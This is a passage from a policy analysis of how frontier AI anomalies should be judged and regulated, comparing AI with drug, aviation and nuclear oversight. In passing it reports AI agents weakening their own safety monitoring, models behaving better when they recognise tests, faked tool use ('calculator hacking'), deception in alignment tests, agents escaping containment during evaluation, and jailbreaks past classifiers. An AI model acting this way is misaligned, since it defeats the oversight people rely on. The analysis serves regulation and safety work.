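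People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Just Security had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully require licensing without a statute. Informal pressure avoids this obstacle because a court has nothing to review when a company complies voluntarily.

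Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Conner objected to the lack of limits on the power to take such action, and that objection would stand even if officials had been right about the jailbreak. Bills in Congress would replace the arrangement with a statute.

The government's technical experts may also have become less independent. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the people who test a model answer to the people who negotiate with its developer, the test findings will be less convincing to everyone else.

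### OpenAI's decisions about its own models

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

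Like Pfizer when it dropped danuglipron, OpenAI could stop for any reason and bore most of the loss itself. The loss was also smaller than for Fable 5 because nobody outside the company relied on the model yet, and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November. Still, the decision is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a warning that no outsider has seen.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that the next warning will get the same treatment. In the reported account, OpenAI gave a general reason but no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether its successor had to pass the same test. A company under competitive pressure could relax an unpublished standard from one model to the next, much as NASA did with its O-rings, and nobody outside would notice.

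In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). This fits the definition of an anomaly better than the Fable 5 jailbreak does. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent. That could be true, but it needs a test that could prove it wrong, just as Merck's explanation about naproxen did. The incidents also make the agents' good record less reassuring, because weaker monitoring can miss other failures.

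### What each decision lacked

| Decision | Threshold stated beforehand | Published reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting Fable 5 | None | Nothing specific in the order; officials gave several accounts later | The government, while in a separate dispute with Anthropic |
| Letting Fable 5 return | None | "Alignment" with US interests | The government, after private talks with Anthropic |
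| Limiting GPT-5.6 | None | A government request | OpenAI, under government pressure |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Company standards, with no pass mark reported | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Judging the agent incidents | None reported | OpenAI described the incidents but could not explain them | OpenAI |

A published threshold would probably have helped most in the case of Fable 5, because Anthropic and the government disagreed more about whether the model's behavior was bad enough to stop a release than about what the model had done. A threshold for the agent incidents would have been harder to write in advance, and an independent judge would have been more useful.

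The White House has taken a small step toward providing one. On December 3 its AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed an accord in September that set no dates. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later. The controls are supposed to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They therefore cover some of the odd behavior that the June order left out.

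The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Even so, an auditor acceptable to both sides could have helped on June 12. Anthropic had already checked by that evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and the auditor could have repeated the check before the government decided whether to keep Fable 5 offline for a second week.

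## What carries over to frontier AI and what does not

Officials halted Fable 5 without the kind of written thresholds that drug, aviation and nuclear regulators had. Whether similar thresholds could work for frontier AI depends on how closely an AI model resembles a drug, an aircraft or a reactor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argued that such comparisons can be useful even where they fail, because they can show why a policy that worked for reactors would not work for AI.

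### A new product with every release

A Boeing 787 built this year is nearly the same as one built last year, so the older aircraft's record is good evidence of how the newer one will perform. But AI companies release a new model every few months, and training can change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended.

The predecessor's record still has some predictive value. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study for OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about its tools. The rates of nine of them changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Assuming that the old rates would continue did at least as well overall as the team's much more elaborate forecast.

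But the other 11 rates changed by more than that, and a new model can misbehave in ways its predecessor didn't. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A predecessor's record is therefore decent evidence about common, familiar faults but poor evidence about new ones.

### Products that can recognize a test

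An AI model may detect cues that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a reactor vessel behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

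A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning is more worrying. In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, the model reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Automated graders also judged that such reasoning affected its decisions more often in those tests than in realistic simulations.

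If a flawed AI model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, it will pass recognizable tests about as often as a sound model. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then close to 1, so another thousand clean results add almost no evidence that the model is sound.

OpenAI's remedy was to replay real conversations. It cut off each conversation with an older AI model after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. In these replays, all three of OpenAI's measures of test awareness came within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. The problem seems fixable, at least for a company with millions of recent conversations to replay.

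### Attackers and shared faults

Unlike the neutrons that damage a reactor vessel, people can search for the weakest point in an AI model's safeguards and share what they find. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often the safeguards will fail under deliberate misuse. Attackers can also keep trying. If each request for dangerous instructions has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who sends 300 requests has about a 95% chance of getting the instructions at least once.

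Every copy of an AI model also has the same faults. Aircraft software is similar, and about 6,000 Airbus aircraft potentially had the same vulnerable program. Drugs are different because their effects vary between patients.

Shared faults often affect only a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave small AI models thousands of variations on school math problems. In one problem, a juggler had 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and the model had to calculate how many golf balls were blue, given the fraction that were. About 82% of the errors that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made on this problem came when the fraction was 2/7. In one example, it answered 12 instead of 24. A clean record among users who never ask about sevenths would be no evidence about this fault, and the failure rate could jump if new users did.

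### Easier to rerun and withdraw

In other respects AI models are much easier to investigate than the older products. A developer can run a model on the same input 10,000 times and then do the same with the previous version, whereas nobody could repeat the same moment of the JetBlue A320's flight. If a strange answer appears 40 times with the new version and never with the old one, the developer knows, perhaps within an afternoon, that the anomaly is real, roughly how common it is for that input and which release introduced it. The CDC needed about three months to get comparably clear evidence about RotaShield.

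These comparisons don't reveal the root cause, though. They are also harder to do with agents, because an agent's behavior also depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed.

Developers can also withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in less than five hours because it had kept the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, on servers it controlled. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so no regulator can recall them the way it could ground a fleet of aircraft. A regulator should therefore want much stronger evidence before weights are published than before a release the developer can reverse.

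### A billion requests a day

By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail up to about 30,000 times a day. Such a service would receive 100,000 requests, the number in the entire test, in about nine seconds.

To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. Whether that is necessary depends on the kind of failure. Thirty thousand wrong arithmetic answers a day might be tolerable, but one usable recipe for a biological weapon might not be. A single failure rate for everything an AI model does would therefore make little sense.

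Measuring a rare failure also takes many runs. Kim and colleagues calculated that it takes about 10 million to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated the chance that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test records whether it did. That chance can be above zero even if the prompt has not yet produced a harmful answer. Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high chances, so they studied how high those chances get as the number of prompts grows.

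Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. They found that it often follows

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

where A and k are constants fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is three quarters:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one | Basis |
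|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably see no harmful answers. But a million prompts would probably include one that produced a harmful answer about once in 18 tries.

Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation, rather than the chance that it would give any useful answer.

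Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a clean test is misleading, but not to show that an AI model meets a strict limit. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also depended on future prompts resembling the test prompts, which is least likely when the prompts come from attackers.

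Newer methods need fewer runs but apply to narrower problems. Kim and colleagues test inputs that are likely to cause failures more often than they would normally come up, then give each failure on them less weight. If the fraction 2/7 comes up ten times as often in the test as it normally would, each failure on it counts for a tenth as much. This reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156, though only for small AI models and math problems.

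In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. A tester might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, try variations on them, and again keep the top tenth. If three such stages reach the target length, the probability of an answer that long is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 runs, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they measured only runaway or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

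OpenAI's replay method is the most useful of these for a regulator, because the company compared its forecasts with what happened after release. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which the team predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay and the real service. The method also can't reliably find very rare failures. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

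Even so, published forecasts would give frontier AI predictions that an observation can contradict, which it has mostly lacked. A rate 21 times higher than predicted would be an anomaly in much the same sense as reactor steel that is more brittle than its trend curve predicts.

### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) go further and propose certifying AI systems against a numerical limit. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then have to pass a statistical test.

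The tester takes many inputs that the system handles correctly, makes small random changes to each, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the right one, even if none did during the test. The tester then averages the results across inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

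The bell curve allows a small test to support a claim about rare failures, but it is unreliable for language models. When researchers added random typos to text, the scores often did not fit the curve, even after a standard correction. Levy and Perl point out that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That error is small when the true failure rate is about 5%, but their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

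The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

after n inputs, where α is the accepted chance that the true rate is outside it. With α at 1%, reducing the margin to one in a billion takes about 2.3 billion billion inputs, even if every result is perfect. At a billion inputs a second, the test would last 73 years. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would need a more practical 2.3 million. The braking system is only an illustration, with no measured failure rate, and the certificate would not cover attackers or inputs outside the chosen range.

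The proposal's first step is more promising than its test. A published failure rate would be hard to relax once the results were known, like the limits the FDA set for diabetes drugs in 2008.

### Assurance without a theory

Physics helps explain why neutron dose, temperature and copper content affect reactor steel, so engineers have some basis for predicting how untested steel will behave. No accepted theory does this for AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of critical systems, say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that evaluators need theories that take them "from something measured to something useful". They think that without such a theory, random tests and simulated attacks provide only "very low confidence".

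Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the AI model. They want regulators to judge AI as part of a whole system, as the FAA does with software. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but doesn't certify software separately, because its dangers depend on the aircraft it helps to control. A system that uses AI should include guards, which are simpler components that engineers understand well and that check what the AI model does. A guard on an agent that pays bills could block every transfer above $1,000, regardless of why the agent proposed it. The steel box around the 787's battery does much the same job.

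This works when checking an action is easier than choosing it. No simple rule can recognize every dangerous answer about chemistry or hacking, so developers use other AI systems as guards. Fable 5's classifiers were such guards, and researchers got past them within two days. Guards therefore suit agents with a few well-defined powers better than they suit a general chatbot.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend an assurance case, a written argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. Anyone reviewing it can add a doubt, which stays open until someone refutes it or accepts it as a remaining risk. An unexplained anomaly could be such a doubt. NASA might have found it harder to keep flying with damaged O-rings if each launch approval had required an explicit explanation of why they were eroding.

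### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a government veto that depends on the results. They argue that it works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI does not clearly meet:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product is easy to define | A particular molecule | Developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which changes the risk |
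| Regulators know what to look for | Liver damage, heart damage and other familiar harms | Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
| Regulators can see the tests | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Developers do much of the testing privately and document it inconsistently |
| Secret development is difficult | Insurers and doctors deal mainly with approved drugs | Small or foreign developers may escape notice, though large training runs need data centers that regulators could monitor |
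| The product is fairly safe before release | An unsold drug sits on a shelf | Someone could steal the weights |

The last condition now looks even weaker than it did in 2024. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents escaped containment and compromised another organization's systems. This happened during evaluation, so a veto over release would have come too late to prevent it.

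Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The United States began regulating drugs in 1906 without the power to block most new ones. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as scientists developed better tests. They suggest that AI regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and from improvements in testing. They acknowledge that the main weakness of this approach is that the first severe failure may be hard to recover from.

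Some of these conditions would also be easier for a government to create than others. A law could define the product as an AI model together with its safeguards and tools, require a new review after major changes, and give inspectors access to test results. But it could not list harms that nobody has thought of. It is therefore more plausible for regulators to approve a model after testing for specific dangers they already know how to measure, such as skill at hacking, than to certify that it is safe in general.

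### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift that led NASA to accept damaged O-rings. From the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, they identify four causes: pressure to deliver, treating past success as proof of safety, organizations in which warnings don't reach decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence. They see all four in AI. For example, companies are racing one another and largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

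This is good reason to think the conditions for drift exist, but weak evidence that drift is happening. The paper has no new data from inside AI companies, and all its historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that safety researchers could also resign, and safety policies could also change, at companies that are learning. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against drift.

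They do suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety findings. If standards are slipping, the policies should become more permissive after competitors' releases. Many of the policies and their revision histories are public, so outside researchers could check this without the companies' cooperation.

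## Decision rules for frontier AI approvals, tested on past cases

After the Fable 5 halt, Anthropic and several members of Congress proposed rules for deciding when a problem with a frontier AI model is serious enough to act on. Most of the proposals deal with dangers that someone can already describe, so they are less useful for unexplained anomalies.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. The scale has four criteria:

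| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same thing | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already online |

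The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about capability gain. Amazon's method would score low on it because other AI models could find the same software flaws. If officials had had this scale on June 12, they would at least have known which test to run first.

Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores, and averaging them would be a mistake. Suppose each runs from 1 to 4. A secret, laborious method that gives expert help with attacking power grids might score 4, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.75. A popular trick that produces nothing beyond an ordinary web search might score 1, 1, 4 and 4, for an average of 2.5. It would make more sense to use capability gain and breadth to determine how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two criteria to determine how quickly it must be fixed. Even then, discoverability can go from low to high as soon as someone posts the method online.

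The company promised to start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, and that is very late to start deploying a fix. The company did not name a score at which it would withdraw an AI model.

The scale also assumes an attacker using a jailbreak, so it can't score what OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's safety monitoring without anyone jailbreaking them. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks also has an interest in low scores. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. Outsiders should be able to check the scores, though this conflict of interest doesn't make the scale wrong.

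### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three serious frontier AI bills were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version required developers to report "critical safety incidents", which included theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counted only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain its agents' behavior, so it could have argued in good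 faith that the incidents did not demonstrate such a risk. "Loss of control" might have covered them, but the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) do not explain the phrase.

The July bill's rules for emergency orders were better. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend an AI model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

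These requirements would have fixed much of what was wrong with the Fable 5 order, but they would not have settled whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough. The July bill defined a catastrophic risk partly as help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that help from other companies' public AI models is publicly available. But the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere applied only if the other source was not a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. The government could have argued from that wording that other chatbots' answers don't count as publicly available.

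The SAFE AI Act is stronger because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. An evaluator could see an anomaly before the company had decided how to describe it. Hashim and colleagues considered delay the bill's biggest problem, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start and companies now release new models every few months. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but an unexplained anomaly would rarely be enough to justify using it, because the power applies to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in the words of Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

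Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Licensing is probably the best of the three approaches for an anomaly that appears before release, because the regulator can withhold approval until the developer explains it. It is less useful for anomalies that first appear once the model is in use, or during testing inside the company.

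All three bills would benefit from a power like the FDA's to stop a trial when the agency lacks the information to assess the risk. The July FRONTIER bill came closest, since it let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. But the Secretary still had to determine that catastrophe was imminent, and might know only that an anomaly was unexplained and could be serious.

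### What developers must already report

California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

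The deadlines are reasonable, but the definitions leave out most anomalies. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions also require actual harm for some incidents, though both cover AI models that deceive their developers. If an AI model escaped its developer's control for a day and hurt nobody, the developer might have nothing to report under either state's law.

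Drug companies have a broader duty to report any suspected serious reaction that their own summary of the drug doesn't list. Legislators could apply the same test to AI developers, who usually publish a description of a model's known behavior at release. Developers would have to report any potentially serious behavior that the description leaves out, even if no one was hurt. They could avoid reports by listing every conceivable fault in the description, so the regulator would also need to reject vague lists.

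### Seven draft rules

The seven rules below combine lessons from the drug, aviation, nuclear, space and AI cases. No agency or legislator has proposed them as a set.

1. Rank each anomaly by the worst harm it could credibly cause. A harm is credible if someone can describe how it would happen and no test has ruled it out. The A320 that pitched down in 2025 caused only minor injuries, but regulators acted because a stronger movement could have broken an aircraft.
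2. Decide before testing how many cases will trigger a response. At NASA, the amount of O-ring erosion that managers would tolerate rose as the damage got worse.
3. Count a record only for the conditions it covers. No shuttle had launched below 53°F before Challenger.
4. Give every open anomaly a deadline, after which operation stops unless someone has resolved it. European aviation guidance limits flying time with a known defect in this way.
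5. After a halt, resume only when someone has fixed a confirmed cause or has contained the consequences and tested the containment. The Comet resumed flights with neither, and the 787 resumed with a steel box.
6. Do not reclassify a repeated anomaly as normal unless a reviewer with no stake in the schedule agrees. NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem before it lost Columbia.
7. Publish the reasons for a halt and the conditions for ending it, and choose the narrowest restriction that works. The Fable 5 order had no published reasons. France's age limit on the AstraZeneca vaccine is a good example of a narrow restriction.

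Regulators should immediately restrict a product after even one anomaly that could kill many people. For lesser harms, reaching the trigger should start an investigation with a deadline, because immediate restrictions would halt products over statistical flukes.

### Setting a trigger and a deadline

OpenAI's replays of real conversations suggest how a trigger could work. Suppose a developer predicts that an AI model will mislead users about its tools in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. A check of a million real conversations after release should then find about 20 cases. A trigger of 32 cases is sensible in theory, because the count will reach 32 less than 1% of the time if the prediction is right, but about 91% of the time if the true rate is twice as high.

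This trigger would go off too often, because even OpenAI's better forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two or more. For a minor fault, the regulator could set the trigger at five times the forecast instead. For a serious fault, it might keep the lower trigger and accept that many investigations will find only a bad forecast.

Regulators should set deadlines for fixing an unexplained AI behavior in requests rather than days. Suppose the behavior could cause serious harm as often as once in 100 million requests, and the regulator will accept an expected 0.1 harms before a fix. The AI model may then handle 10 million more requests. A service with a billion requests a day would reach that limit in about 14 minutes, while a trial with 100,000 requests a day could continue for 100 days. A longer deadline is therefore realistic only for a small group of users, and a large service would have to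 restrict the model immediately or show that the rate of harm is much lower.

### Seven past decisions

The table applies the rules to seven decisions, using what officials knew or could readily have checked at the time.

| Case | Known at the time | What the rules would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January 1986 | Repeated O-ring erosion; no launches below 53°F | Outside review of the erosion before further flights; no launch at 31°F | NASA launched, and seven people died |
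| Davis-Besse, late 2001 | Cracked nozzles at a similar plant; no recent clear view of the whole vessel head | Shutdown and inspection by December 31 | The NRC accepted February 16; the inspection led to the discovery of a deep cavity |
| 787 batteries, January 2013 | One battery fire in under 52,000 flight hours, against a forecast of one failure in 10 million | Grounding after the first fire; return with tested containment | The FAA grounded it nine days later, after a second failure, and approved a steel enclosure |
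| 737 MAX, December 2018 | One crash; an untested assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would cope | A short deadline to test the assumption on airline pilots, then grounding if nobody had | The aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed in March |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021 | Six cases of a very rare illness, all in women aged 18 to 48 | An immediate pause, perhaps only for younger women | A ten-day pause for everyone, then return with a warning |
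| Stroke signal, January 2023 | An excess in one database but not in several others | Continued use while the investigation went on | The agencies kept recommending the booster |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A narrow jailbreak in a very capable AI model; other AI models could find the same flaws | A brief restriction on hacking requests, with written reasons | Both models went offline for everyone, Fable 5 for 18 days |

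The rules do worst on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They would have supported the pause but blocked resuming vaccinations, because nobody had found what in the vaccine caused the clots or how to prevent them. Yet resuming was reasonable for people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. The rule on resuming therefore needs an exception for products whose risk is well measured and clearly smaller than the benefit to the people exposed to it. Frontier AI would seldom qualify, because few of its severe risks are well measured, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that helped the attacker.

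The 737 MAX result is also less certain than it looks in the table. A deadline based on the European limit would have depended on a guess about pilots. If an engineer had assumed in good faith that one in 50 pilots would fail, the limit would have been more than eight months, and the second crash would still have happened. The deadline in the table avoids this problem because it is based on how long a test would take. Simulator sessions with airline pilots should have taken weeks, but they might not have revealed how hard the aircraft was to recover.

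At Davis-Besse, the rules would have brought the inspection forward by only about seven weeks. Nobody had predicted the cavity, so the rules would have led the NRC to the inspection it needed, but for a different reason. A rule that does this is still useful, because people often fail to guess what an anomaly means.

These results overstate how well the rules work. Someone who knew how the cases ended wrote the seven rules to fit them, so good answers on the same cases are weak evidence. Disasters are also far more common among these cases than among anomalies in general. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 anomalies are dangerous, and that the rules would halt 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. That would mean 9 correct halts and 99 false alarms. If the rules halted only 1% of the harmless ones, there would be about 10 false alarms, but seven famous cases can't show whether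 the rate is 10% or 1%.

A fairer test would use cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, such as the 603 drug signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. Reviewers could read what the agency knew when each signal appeared, apply the rules without knowing the outcome, and then compare their decisions with the later evidence. This would take a lot of work, but far less than testing the rules on live AI models.

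### Gaming and silence

If a developer knows that 32 cases trigger an investigation, it can stop counting at 31. It could also split one fault into several categories, run fewer tests or train the AI model to pass them. An outside body should therefore choose the tests and define the categories. It can publish the triggers but keep the test questions secret.

Discouraged reporting is a harder problem, because employees have a strong reason not to look closely if one honest report can take a product offline. The penalties in the July FRONTIER bill might not have outweighed this. A company that barely qualified for the bill's top tier would take in about $4.6 million a day, while the penalty for a reporting violation was at most $1 million a day. Hiding an incident could therefore cost the company less than a halt, even if it expected to be caught.

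Drug regulation partly addresses companies' reluctance to report problems, since a safety report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that AI incident forms allow as much information as possible but require as little as possible, so that companies report without fear of leaks. Regulators could also treat an anomaly more leniently if the developer reported it than if someone else found it. None of this works well for the most severe anomalies, which would lead to a restriction even if the developer reported them. For those, having evaluators inside the company would be better than relying on the company to report.

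### The cost of halts, and rivals who don't stop

Halting a widely used AI model can hurt hospitals, businesses and the people defending computer networks, which is a good argument against a rule whose only response is a complete shutdown. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The ability to throttle is especially valuable. If 2% of requests carry nearly all of the danger, blocking them removes most of the risk and leaves the other 98% alone. But the dangerous requests are hard to recognize, particularly if the anomaly is a failure of the classifier that is supposed to identify them.

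Critics also point out that foreign developers would keep working while domestic ones were restricted. International agreement doesn't look close. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift in international meetings away from AI safety and toward sovereignty, investment and adoption. But how much ground a domestic developer would lose depends on what the regulator restricts. A two-week limit on releasing a model costs the developer at most two weeks of sales, and its researchers can keep working. A long ban on training would reduce its lead much more.

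Rivals also affect how much harm a halt prevents. Halting an American AI model achieves little if a foreign company already offers one that can do the same damage. A halt does more good when nobody else has the capability, and the developer is then far enough ahead to absorb some delay. The rivalry objection is therefore strongest when a domestic halt would accomplish least, and a regulator that compares each AI model with its competitors has already taken much of that objection into account.

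### Can anyone write judgment down?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and never changing them would not work, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Freedman prefers a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Freedman is right about frozen rules, since any list of dangerous behaviors would be out of date within a year, and people would still have to decide which harms are credible and which restriction is narrowest. But the seven rules mostly determine when someone has to make a judgment, who makes it and what they must write down. The NRC's procedure after Davis-Besse works much the same way. The managers who launched Challenger had plenty of freedom to use their judgment and used it to change what counted as acceptable.

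Real-world outcomes are also a poor way to judge verifiers when the failures they are meant to prevent are rare disasters. Suppose a verifier approves AI models that together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It has a 99% chance of a perfect record after ten years, so customers could not tell it from a verifier whose approved models were a hundred times safer. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes would work much better for common failures.

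Policy groups also disagree over who should do the checking. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that one proposed framework assumed a private industry of assessors that would have to start from scratch. The institute thought the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. The government would need enough staff to keep up with every release, and those staff would need protection from officials negotiating with the companies.

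### Numbers nobody can yet supply

Several of the rules need figures that don't exist for frontier AI:

- How often sound AI models show a given anomaly. Without this, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.
- How often an anomaly of a given kind leads to serious harm, which determines the deadline.
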